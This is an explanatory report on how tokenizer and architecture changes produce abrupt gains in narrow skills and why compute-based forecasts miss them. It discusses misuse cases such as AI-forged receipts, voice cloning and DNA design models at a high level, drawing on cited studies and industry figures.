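Meister also compared models attempting the same problem and found that those whose tokenizers split it into better-aligned tokens were not significantly more likely to solve it. The result was the same for five code models from other developers.

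### Predicting an unseen tokenizer

Meister then used the custom tokenizers to fit formulas that predict four scores from the tokenizer measures. She applied the formulas to the models with the two tokenizers she had not trained herself, Llama 3's and Mistral Nemo's. Six of the eight results fell inside ranges meant to contain 90 percent of outcomes, but the ranges were wide. On one measure of prediction error, the formula predicted that Llama 3's tokenizer would rank first among 40, but it came 21st.

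One researcher concludes that formulas for predicting a tokenizer's effect from its measured properties are good enough to discard clearly unsuitable tokenizers but not to choose between close candidates. The formulas also don't apply to byte-level models, because most of the measures describe how a tokenizer builds and uses its vocabulary, and they become trivial when every token is one byte. Developers still have to train a model to find out what switching to bytes would do.

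### No general score for tokenizers

Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, tested whether any measure predicts performance more widely. They compared 159 models: the 14 from TokSuite, 45 English models from a 2024 study, and 100 of their own, trained separately in English, Thai, Urdu, Amharic and Vietnamese. They calculated 29 tokenizer measures and tested the models on 48 benchmarks in nine languages.

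Of the 29 measures, 19 had a statistically significant correlation with performance, but the strongest correlation was only 0.27, which accounts for about 7 percent of the variation. It was for the number of tokens that begin with a space. Larger vocabularies tend to have more of these tokens, and larger vocabularies also make the model larger because each token needs its own embedding. After model size was accounted for, the count explained only another 0.2 percent of the variation. Combining two measures never explained more than 9 percent. Without the tests on which most models were guessing, only nine measures were still significant.

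Strong correlations did appear in individual cases. A new measure of how closely tokens match natural units of language had a correlation of −0.85 with average performance in TokSuite's English results. Models whose tokenizers matched these units better tended to perform worse, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. In their own 100 models, the measure showed no consistent relationship with performance. They warn that a study of a few tasks in one language or one model family will often find a significant correlation that doesn't hold elsewhere.

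The same data show that an average can hide a large effect on one task. The best and worst TokSuite models differed by 4.5 percentage points when scores were averaged over five languages, but by 46 points (36 to 82 percent) on ANALOGICAL, a test of analogies.

The model with the multilingual BERT tokenizer accounts for most of that gap. It scored 36 percent, and the next lowest scored 70. Without it, the range is about 13 points, still three times the 4-point range of the remaining models' English averages. The BERT model's score on BLiMP, a grammar test, was a typical 83 percent, so it would not have predicted the model's poor result on analogies.

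In English, spelling test scores correlated only weakly with the general score, with correlations from 0.07 to 0.23 across three sets of letter-level and altered-text tasks. The correlation in Farsi was much stronger, at 0.86, but it came from one task with 40 questions.

ByT5 led on two letter-level tests, CUTE and EXECUTE, but came ninth of 14 on average across all the tests in this category. These models were not trained on dedicated spelling exercises, and Minixhofer and colleagues found that such exercises matter more than the switch to bytes. In general English performance, ByT5 came 12th and TokenMonster 13th, although both had done well on robustness. ByT5's low rank may partly reflect how little text it was trained on.

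Lopardo and colleagues question whether developers should use spelling tests to choose a tokenizer. Their doubt is reasonable if the goal is the best model overall, but the weak correlation also makes a general score a poor substitute for testing a narrow skill directly when trying to predict that skill.

### Linking a mechanism to a skill

Altıntaş et al. and Lopardo et al. studied some of the same models, and their findings on how much can be predicted from a tokenizer conflict less than they seem to. A tokenizer can strongly affect one skill while barely changing the average over many tasks, and a measure that works for one skill can fail for another or predict an effect in the wrong direction.

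A forecaster can work out some of a tokenizer's effects in advance from its specification. XGLM's tokenizer converts decorative characters, such as letters in circles, into plain ones before the model receives them. Anyone who read its specification could have predicted that these characters would do little harm to the model's accuracy. XGLM lost 11 percent of its accuracy, while the other 13 models lost between 51 and 61 percent. The specification also implies that XGLM can't write those characters.

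For each of four tokenizer properties, the table lists a skill it clearly affected and a related skill it affected little or not at all. The figures for sums come from Singh and Strouse's experiment, in which commas made GPT-3.5's tokenizer group digits from the right.

| Tokenizer property | Clear effect | Little or no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Converts decorative characters to plain ones (XGLM) | Decorative text: 11% loss, compared with at least 51% for the others | Optional accents: 49% loss, compared with an average of 44% |
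| Reads single bytes (ByT5) | English spelling and grammar errors: 4% loss, compared with an average of 11% | Scientific notation: 29% loss, compared with an average of 28% |
| Groups digits from the right | Long sums: accuracy rose from 76% to 98% | School word problems: gains of 2 to 4 points |
| Doesn't let tokens cross line breaks | MBPP: accuracy rose from 2% to 22% | HumanEval: accuracy fell from 18% to 15% |

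For the first three properties, a forecaster can tell from the tokenizer whether the skill in the middle column will improve or get worse, but not by how much. The line-break case is harder because MBPP and HumanEval both test Python, which uses line breaks in its grammar, and a forecaster would have needed to know why only one of them was sensitive to line breaks. A forecast therefore has to name the exact task as well as the mechanism, and a trial run is still the only reliable way to find out how large the gain will be.

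### Limits of small models

Trial runs on small models can also miss a tokenizer's effect. On MMLU, where each question has four options, all 14 TokSuite models scored between 23 and 26 percent, about what guessing would give. A tokenizer that greatly helped a capable model could therefore show no benefit there. The other two model families in Lopardo and colleagues' study scored near zero on most spelling tasks, so the study's conclusion about spelling depends on TokSuite alone.

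Small models can also exaggerate the effect of vocabulary size. The TokSuite models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion total parameters because their embedding tables differ in size. In a much larger model, the same difference in vocabulary would account for a far smaller share of the parameters.

Tokenizer rankings also change with model size. Meister ranked 18 tokenizers by their models' prediction error at four model sizes. About one pair of tokenizers in eight changed order between 0.6 and 1.27 billion parameters, more than in either of the two earlier size increases, so there was no sign that the rankings were becoming more stable as models grew.

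The most serious limit for forecasting is that a skill may appear only in larger models. Small trials can therefore show that a tokenizer makes a skill harder to learn, but not that the difficulty will last. PaLM's spelling, for example, became nearly perfect only in its larger versions, which were still character-blind. A trial of a billion-parameter model could easily have suggested that the tokenizer made good spelling impossible. None of the three studies tested models that reason at length before answering, which is how many products got around their tokenizers.

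## Why do forecasts based on compute miss gains of this kind?

Small trial runs are one way to forecast the effect of a design change, but outsiders more often extrapolate from compute, the total computation used in training. They first predict a model's average error on ordinary text from its compute, and then predict its score on a task from that error. This can work well while the design stays the same, but a new tokenizer, text encoder or architecture can make either prediction inaccurate.

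### From compute to a task score

The step from compute to error relies on a fitted curve. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, here in simpler letters:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ

*L* is the average error, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. Researchers estimate *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β from small models. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so a forecaster can work out the lowest error achievable with a larger compute budget.

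The constants in a compute scaling curve describe one design. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high error level, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A forecaster who fitted the curve to LSTMs would therefore have underestimated transformers, by a wider margin at larger compute budgets.

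Researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score from its error. The score stays near the guessing rate while the error is high, then climbs and levels off as the error falls. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested such curves on 66 tasks, using each model's true error as input, so any mistakes had to come from the step between error and score. The mistakes were about four times as large for unfamiliar models, including the part-recurrent Olmo Hybrid, as for repeat runs of familiar ones. The unfamiliar models also differed in size and training data, so architecture may explain only part of the difference.

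Some gains bypass both steps because they come after the main training run. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training, for example to follow instructions, can change task scores substantially without changing the compute of the main run. Having a model reason before answering can also do this. Much of the improvement in language models' spelling came from these two methods, so a forecast based on the main run's compute would have missed it even with a perfect curve.

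### Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer

A forecaster who wants to compare models with different tokenizers needs a common measure of error. Error per token won't do, because a token can be one letter or a whole word. The usual remedy is bits per byte, which many papers call independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, show that it isn't. It is the product of two quantities that both depend on the tokenizer:

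bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token.

Scoring untrained models isolates the tokenizer's effect, because these models give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Each token then takes log₂ *V* bits to encode, where *V* is the vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary splits the text into fewer tokens, but each one takes more bits, and the two effects don't cancel. The table shows the result on English web text.

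| Vocabulary | Bytes per token | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (single bytes) | 1.0 | 8.0 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 4.5 | 14.6 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 5.1 | 20.0 | 3.93 |

One of these models appears far better than the others, although none has learned anything. The tokenizer causes the difference. Developers build its vocabulary from real text, so common words are single tokens, and even random tokens look more like English than random bytes do. The best vocabulary size also varies with the text, from 504 tokens for Hindi to about 117,000 for Russian.

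Even after training, bits per byte is not a good guide to task scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo used models that Meister had trained with 85 tokenizers on the same documents in the same order. They compared each model's bits per byte on the text of four tests with its scores on those tests. If lower bits per byte meant a higher score, the correlations would be close to −1. They were +0.02 for grammar (BLiMP), −0.22 and −0.28 for two sets of Python problems (MBPP and HumanEval), and −0.30 for school mathematics (GSM8K). Even the strongest accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Noise in the scores weakens the correlations, but even with that noise, each could have been more than twice as strong.

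One reason is that bits per byte includes things that accuracy doesn't measure. To answer a multiple-choice question with four written answers correctly, a model has to write one of the four answers instead of some other text, and it has to pick the right one. Bits per byte measures both, while accuracy depends only on the choice among the four. For an untrained model with a vocabulary of about 39,000 tokens, a correct answer on the MMLU test takes about 135 bits, and only 40 of those come from the choice. In 49 trained models, changing the tokenizer mostly affected the number of bits needed to write one of the four answers instead of other text.

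Measuring a model's loss on the choice separately from its loss on the whole answer can help a forecaster. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.89 with loss on the choice, but only −0.37 with loss on the whole answer. On MMLU, the two losses predicted accuracy about equally poorly.

Tomasz Limisiewicz, a tokenization researcher, replied that bits per byte is a good early signal if one measures it on a sample of the training mixture instead of the test's own text. The data partly support him, since error on such a sample had a correlation of −0.65 with GSM8K scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo answer that the result depends on the choice of text. On multilingual text, models with higher error did better on MBPP, with a correlation of +0.36. A forecaster can use the −0.65 correlation without knowing its cause, but doesn't know in advance which text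 will give a useful signal for an untested skill.

A more serious challenge comes from a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which Lourie and colleagues (2026) rely on, that models with equal error have equal capabilities if their training data are the same, even when their tokenizers differ. The two findings can both hold if one comes from models with widely different errors and the other from models with similar errors. Schaeffer and Koyejo showed how much this matters by reanalyzing an earlier study of vocabulary size. Two measures of error had a correlation of 0.989 across models of many sizes, which fell to 0.057 once they removed the differences between sizes.

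The rule is also doubtful for narrow skills. Rabe and colleagues added spelling information to token embeddings, which greatly improved letter counting but barely lowered overall error. A forecast based on overall error would therefore have predicted almost no change in letter counting.

### How scoring makes smooth progress look abrupt

All-or-nothing scoring makes steady progress look more abrupt the longer the text is. If errors are independent and *p* is the chance of getting each letter right, the chance of getting every letter right is *p*¹⁰ for a ten-letter word and *p*ⁿ for a text of *n* letters.

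| Chance of getting each letter right | 10-letter word | 50-letter sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 95% |

As the model's accuracy per letter rises from 95 to 99 percent, it goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at the sign, while it already got the word right more than half the time. It gets the word right half the time when about 7 percent of its letters are wrong, but reaches that rate on the sign only when 1.4 percent are wrong. The same steady progress therefore produces an abrupt gain at a different time for each length of text. A forecaster who counted only perfect signs would see almost no progress until shortly before the jump.

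Real errors are not independent, so the formula can underestimate or overestimate accuracy. Suppose a model spells 95 percent of words perfectly and gets every letter wrong in the rest. It gets 95 percent of letters right, so the formula would predict that it spells 60 percent of ten-letter words correctly, but it spells 95 percent. T5-based generators made errors somewhat like this, since they misspelled some words in every attempt. But image generators get more letters wrong as texts grow longer and layouts more crowded, so the formula would overestimate their success on long signs if it used their accuracy on short words.

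Counting letter errors removes only the suddenness caused by the scoring method. If a new text encoder raises *p* from 0.93 to 0.99 in one release, letter accuracy also jumps, and earlier models' results show no trend leading up to the jump.

### The emergence debate

Researchers have argued about sudden gains since at least 2022, when Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have. On some tasks, models below a certain size do no better than chance and show no trend, so extrapolating from their scores does not predict the later gain. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that all-or-nothing measures create the apparent jumps, and that many of them become smooth curves when measures give partial credit.

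Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with parts of both positions. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets their starting weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

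As the models grew, the share of successful runs generally rose gradually, but the most common result switched suddenly from failure to success. Researchers usually train only one large model of each size, so they can see either a jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck. All-or-nothing scoring alone doesn't explain the jumps, because successful and failed runs still formed two separate groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the error on the worst-predicted token.

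A similar pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. Researchers reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times, and each time trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10 percent the models split into two groups, and above 20 percent all 80 scored around the guessing rate or higher. Changing the data had much the same effect as changing the model's size. Resetting two parts of a trained model is only a rough substitute for training it again from scratch, which would have taken far more compute.

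The dispute was mainly about what happens as models grow. A new tokenizer or encoder is a separate issue because it can change how hard a skill is to learn for models of every size.

### Why a skill can wait for one component

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the insides of models at the moment a skill appears. It uses the Pythia family of open language models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, although timing varied between runs of the same size.

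In each successful run the researchers examined, the probability of the right answer jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next, at the same point as the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to. They copied 16 of these attention patterns from the model just after the jump into the copy saved just before it, and this restored most of the missing ability. The rest of the network had evidently developed most of what the skill required before the jump, and the missing attention patterns were limiting its performance.

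Scale helps models get past this bottleneck, but design changes can too. On an artificial task in which each output depends on three bits of the input, transformers learned in sudden steps. With the correct attention pattern built in, they learned the task smoothly and almost at once. MLP-Mixer, an architecture that combines tokens differently, learned the right pattern about ten times as efficiently as a transformer. These results come from only one artificial task, but they show how a design change could make a skill appear earlier when it otherwise seems to depend on size.

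### Predicting single tasks

Performance on a single task often doesn't follow a smooth trend, even when the design stays the same. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved predictably as error fell on only 18 (39 percent). On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to extrapolate or showed no trend.

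Small changes to the method could also alter the trend. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another when the researchers measured error on ordinary web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. The question-answering scores were the same in both comparisons, so the reversal came from the choice of text for measuring error.

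Better forecasting methods can recover some of the lost information. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network on records of earlier training runs. The network receives a model's predicted probability for each of 256,000 pieces of text, not just the average, along with the model's earlier task scores. Its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points over the 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for the S-shaped curves. It also did better on unfamiliar architectures.

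This method still can't forecast the effect of a design change before training, because it needs scores from the first 20 percent of the new model's run, which a new tokenizer may already have affected. A low average error over 66 tasks can also hide a large error on one of them. The method is therefore more useful to a developer with a run in progress than to an outsider trying to predict which skill the next release will improve.

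### What a combined index hides

Forecasters often avoid the noise of single tests by combining many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch AI's capability scale. It gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope α, and chooses the values that best fit

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

The index gives each model a single capability number, and a model should score 50 percent on a test whose difficulty equals that number. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. With only one number per model, the fit treats a large gain on a single test mainly as an error. In a plain average of 38 tests, a rise from 10 to 90 percent on one of them would add about two points. The index doesn't use a plain average, but it dilutes a narrow gain in a similar way. Its tests also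 lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so they may not cover the relevant skill.

Differences between predicted and actual scores can show strengths and weaknesses that the index leaves out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its index value predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that developers optimize for different skills. Similarly, TokSuite's models had close average scores, though their scores on analogies varied widely.

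Even forecasts based on the combined index can miss gains from a change in how models work. Extending the index's trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because of reasoning models. When Ho and colleagues later searched the data for an acceleration, they found that progress had been nearly twice as fast since about spring 2024. That was some months before OpenAI released o1, so reasoning models may not be the whole explanation. The search method Ho and colleagues used also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none.

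*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting test scores, using earlier models to predict later ones. The most accurate method predicted a general capability score from a model's release date, and then the test score from that. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 10.5 when it started from compute. The paper suggests that release dates reflect improvements in design as well as growth in compute. But a forecaster can't tell from a release date which part of the design will change, and so can't predict which narrow skill will jump.

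### The case for compute

Compute can still be a good guide to AI progress as a whole. The benefit of a new design can also depend on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods reduced the compute language models needed for the same performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by adding and removing individual improvements in small models, but could account for less than a factor of 10.

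They attribute much of the difference to growth in compute. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs widened with scale, reaching an estimated factor of 352 at 2023 compute budgets. A better balance between model size and training data contributed another factor of 3.7. Together these two changes account for 88 percent of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, a forecaster who knew about the transformer but ignored growth in compute would have missed most of its benefit.

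The estimate is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found little sign that new methods had changed how quickly error falls with scale, but it fitted curves to published results. Gundlach and colleagues trained both architectures under matched conditions, so their experiments are better evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, though not of its exact size in 2023.

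Researchers can also misjudge a design in small trials because small models are harder to tune. Lourie and colleagues (2026) tried different combinations of training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. As models grew from 4 million to 134 million parameters, the share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9 to 28.1 percent. They recovered an accurate scaling law with 256 combinations per model size, but couldn't recover a reliable one with only 4 or 16. A new tokenizer could therefore look bad in a small trial only because the researchers tried too few settings.

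Larger models often get past a bottleneck without a redesign, as PaLM did with spelling, and this is the strongest argument for forecasting from compute. For such skills, forecasters can use growth in compute to estimate roughly when the existing design will succeed, but a better design can succeed sooner. Gains in average efficiency are a poor guide to which designs will do so. Gundlach and colleagues cite a rough estimate that better tokenizers have made training only 1.68 times as efficient, yet changing how a tokenizer groups digits fixed most of GPT-3.5's errors on long sums.

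## Have dangerous capabilities arrived through changes of this kind?

Some abilities that followed design changes have helped people commit fraud, and some could help them do more serious harm, though others, such as legible lettering and letter counting, are mostly harmless. Known design changes contributed to image models' ability to forge documents, speech models' ability to clone voices and genome models' ability to design DNA. AI models also found weaknesses in internet cryptography in 2026, but outsiders could see no design change behind that ability.

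### Forged documents

An image generator that can write legible text on a sign can also write it on a receipt. Liu and colleagues, whose byte-level encoders fixed much of the misspelling in 2022, warned in the same paper that their work could help people make "fake signs" and other misleading images containing text. They expected public education about misinformation and better digital signatures to be important defences. They identified the skill and its cause, but gave no date and did not estimate the harm.

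OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator on March 25, 2025. Unlike DALL-E 3, which refines a picture out of noise, it generates the picture inside the language model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) links new risks directly to this change, which it says enables the model to alter uploaded pictures, produce photorealistic images, and follow detailed instructions, including instructions to write text. This is OpenAI's explanation rather than a measured effect, because the addendum includes no experiment that separates the architecture from size or training data.

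OpenAI's assessment paid little attention to forgery, so it was a worse guide to what followed than the brief warning from 2022. The company's examples of harm were altered photographs that hurt the people in them, and diagrams or instructions for making weapons. It tested for sexual, violent and hateful images and for instructions for illegal activities, but the addendum has no section on fake documents. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers severe harms, the launch triggered no evaluations beyond those for the original GPT-4o.

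Users soon shared convincing fakes. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* describes forged flight cancellations, bank transfers, university degrees and medical prescriptions. The best measurements are for receipts and come from AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims. AI-generated receipts rose from zero percent of the fraudulent documents its software flagged in March 2025 to 70.8 percent by mid-May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026). The share was about 14 percent in September 2025, according to ICAEW's *Expenses fraud how to spot an AI generated receipt* (2025), which cites the Financial Times.

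The timing fits the new image generator better than GPT-4o as a whole. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in 2024, yet AppZen flagged no AI-generated receipts until after the image generator came out. Google and other companies improved their generators during the same period, so GPT-4o was probably not the only source of these receipts.

The 70.8 percent is a share of detected fakes, not of all receipts or, as the PYMNTS headline suggests, of the money lost to expense fraud. In Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, an AppZen co-founder said fake receipts were still "an extremely small percentage" of those that employees submit. The figure is based on 1,471 receipts, totaling $148,143, from 745 employees at 174 companies. They averaged about $100 each, compared with $182 for older fakes made from templates.

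According to *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026), people who faked receipts before AI generally used templates from disreputable websites. If they only changed tools, the AI share could rise from 0 to 70 percent without any increase in fraud. The share would also rise if AppZen's software got better at recognizing AI-generated images. The data are good evidence that forgers quickly adopted the new generators, but weak evidence about how much extra fraud resulted.

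A survey for Emburse, another company that sells expense software, suggests much wider use. PYMNTS reports that 40 percent of US employees in the survey had used AI to generate a receipt: 19 percent for a purchase that never happened, 15 percent to inflate a real expense and 6 percent to replace a lost receipt. The last group may not have claimed anything false. Expense fraud was also common before the new generator. UTS's *Can you spot a financial fake* (2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 24 percent of employees admitted to it. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure the effect of AI. None of these figures covers forged identity papers.

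### When pictures can carry instructions

Better lettering also increased a more serious risk, because a picture with dense, accurate text can teach much more of what the model knows than one with garbled labels. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test of whether the model's infographics could help a novice make dangerous substances such as biological toxins. An expert on biological weapons judged that a limited number of the infographics were accurate enough to potentially help, so OpenAI applied the safeguards it uses for models with high capability in biology.

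The knowledge in those infographics probably came mostly from text, from which language models had already learned it. If so, legible lettering removed a bottleneck to expressing existing dangerous knowledge in pictures. A forecaster who considered only fake signs would have missed this risk, and one who considered only language models' biology scores might not have thought to test an image generator.

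OpenAI tested the next version more systematically. According to its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the company gave the image models questions from its language-model tests and asked them to write their reasoning and final answer inside a picture. Neither version reached OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity, but the company kept the stricter biology safeguards as a precaution.

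The September 2026 tests still had no category for fake documents. The closest was probably "Nonviolent & Violent Wrongdoing", in which 2.9 percent of prompts to one version and 3.3 percent of prompts to the other produced an unsafe picture that got past the safeguards. For both versions, this was the highest rate in any of the nine categories. OpenAI wrote the prompts to provoke violations, so ordinary use would produce far fewer unsafe pictures. The category covers more than forgery, and the rates don't show how often the safeguards stop a fake receipt.

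### Voice cloning

Speech generators went through a change much like a switch to a new tokenizer. Many systems used to turn text into a mel spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each pitch over time, and then turn the chart into audio. In January 2023, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* presented Microsoft's VALL-E, which replaced the chart with codes from a neural audio codec, a compression program that learns to represent short stretches of sound as entries in a fixed list.

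Speech thus became a sequence of tokens that a language model could continue. To copy a voice, VALL-E takes the new text and a three-second recording of the speaker. The sequence begins with the recording's codes, and the model continues it with codes for the new words in the same voice. *VALL-E 2* (2024) explains that one network produces the coarse codes one after another and a second network fills in the finer codes. The output also keeps the speaker's emotion and the acoustics of the room.

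VALL-E clearly outperformed the best earlier system at imitating voices that were not in its training data, on two standard collections of recordings. It also needed no extra training for each new speaker. But this doesn't show that earlier systems mostly failed, so it is evidence of a large gain but not necessarily an abrupt one.

Besides sound tokens, VALL-E's developers used a huge amount of semi-supervised data, and they concluded that people had underestimated the benefit of simply using more data for speech. A forecaster who knew only about the codec would have missed at least one other cause of the improvement. Qwen-Image's lettering likewise improved through several changes at once.

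In June 2024, the VALL-E 2 team reported the first system to match human speech when imitating unfamiliar speakers. Some earlier systems had reached human quality, but only for a single speaker after training on clean studio recordings. The team changed how VALL-E chooses the next audio code, to deal with repetition, and made it handle codes in groups, which shortens the sequence as merging letters into tokens does for text.

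OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a single network that takes in and produces text, sound and images. During testing, OpenAI found rare cases in which the model unintentionally answered in a voice like the user's. The user's speech is part of the sequence that the model continues, just as the three-second recording is in VALL-E, so a plausible explanation is that the model extended the pattern by continuing in the same voice.

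This is one of the better cases for forecasting from design. Someone who knew how VALL-E worked could reasonably have expected any language model that both takes in and produces speech to be able to copy voices, even if its developer never wanted that ability. OpenAI lists unauthorized voice generation among the risks it evaluated before release, and it added safeguards based on the results.

The harm from voice cloning is much harder to measure than the skill. Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2025, 27 percent more than in 2024, according to Federal Trade Commission data cited in *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report* (Apetrei, 2026). The commission put reported losses to impostor scams, in which a criminal pretends to be someone else, at $3.5 billion. Neither total separates scams that used cloned voices from those that used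 ordinary phone calls, emails or text messages, so voice cloning could have contributed a large amount or a very small one. Both totals also leave out fraud that victims never report.

### Genome models

Language models for DNA can also read either single letters or longer tokens. DNA is a sequence of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T. Some early models, such as DNABERT, read it in short, fixed groups of letters, so inserting a single letter can change every group after it. According to *GENEB* (2026), reading one letter at a time preserves detail that matters for studying single-letter differences between people, but it makes the sequences longer.

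Long sequences are a particular problem for transformers because their attention layers compare every position with every other. Going from 8,192 letters to 131,072 makes the sequence 16 times as long and requires about 256 times as much attention computation. Evo, published in 2024, avoids most of this extra computation by combining some attention layers with Hyena layers, which use long filters to mix information from distant positions. *Language modelling techniques for analysing the impact of human genetic variation* (2025) reports that Evo's computation grew almost in proportion to sequence length, while transformers' computation grew with the square of the length.

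The architecture therefore made it practical to process long stretches of DNA one letter at a time. Evo has 7 billion parameters, processes about 131,000 letters at once and was trained on 2.7 million genomes of bacteria, similar microbes and phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. According to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025), it can generate sequences as long as a genome and design CRISPR complexes, in which a protein and an RNA molecule work together. Its successor, Evo 2, was trained on genomes from all domains of life and can process about a million letters.

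Designing a protein and its RNA partner together requires a model to track distant parts of a sequence, so the longer context is a likely reason for the gain. But *HybriDNA* (2025) notes that an earlier model, HyenaDNA, already read single letters and could take in up to a million of them. The version described in *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) had only 1.6 million parameters and learned from the human reference genome alone. CRISPR systems come from bacteria and other microbes, so no architecture could have learned to design them from that genome. Evo's new ability depended on broader data, and probably also on its size, since it had more than 4,000 times as many parameters as that version of HyenaDNA.

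Comparisons on other genetic tasks do show that design can make up for size. Caduceus, a 7.7-million-parameter model that reads single letters and processes them in both directions, beat the 500-million-parameter Nucleotide Transformer on a set of genetic variants outside protein-coding genes. This resembles ByT5's advantage at spelling over much larger models that don't process individual characters, although the two genome models differ in more than how they read letters.

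*Native Multi-Dimensional Subquadratic Operators via Input Dependent Long Convolutions* (2026) describes a closer comparison. The researchers trained transformers and models based on Evo 2, all with a billion parameters, on the same DNA data for the same number of steps. At the original learning rate, the transformer runs consistently became unstable about a seventh of the way through. For the final runs, the researchers cut the transformers' learning rate to a tenth of its original value.

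The instability suggests that the Evo 2 design was easier to train at that setting, but it doesn't show how well a tuned transformer could perform. The lower learning rate also makes it harder to attribute any difference in the final results to architecture alone.

Evo's developers anticipated a danger, so they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, from the training data. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* accordingly lists phages but no other viruses among Evo 2's sources. The exclusion makes sense only if the dangerous part of the skill depends on data as well as design. So far the danger is a possibility rather than an actual harm.

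### Weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that each company had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods used to secure the internet, while testing unreleased models in recent months. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and were there from the start, so generations of human cryptographers had either missed them or kept them secret. They don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

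The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the gain came from scale, a new architecture, different training data, longer reasoning or better organization of the models' work. They also can't measure the gain, because the companies named no algorithms and published no scores for earlier models on the same problems. Without exact dates, they can't match the discoveries to a particular generation of models.

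Two companies made such discoveries separately, which is some evidence for a shared cause, such as general progress in mathematics and coding. A design change that only one company had made could not explain both results. But both could have made the same design change, since competitors read the same research and often adopt similar methods at about the same time.

A public sign of the skill had come in July, when Claude found weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, including reduced versions of AES, a widely used cipher (OECD, *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns*, 2026). Those results broke no system in use. In August, more than 100 organizations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter about AI-enabled hacking (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). The letter called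 for better defences against attacks in general and did not make a forecast about cryptography. The July results were the more useful warning because they came from the same kind of task.

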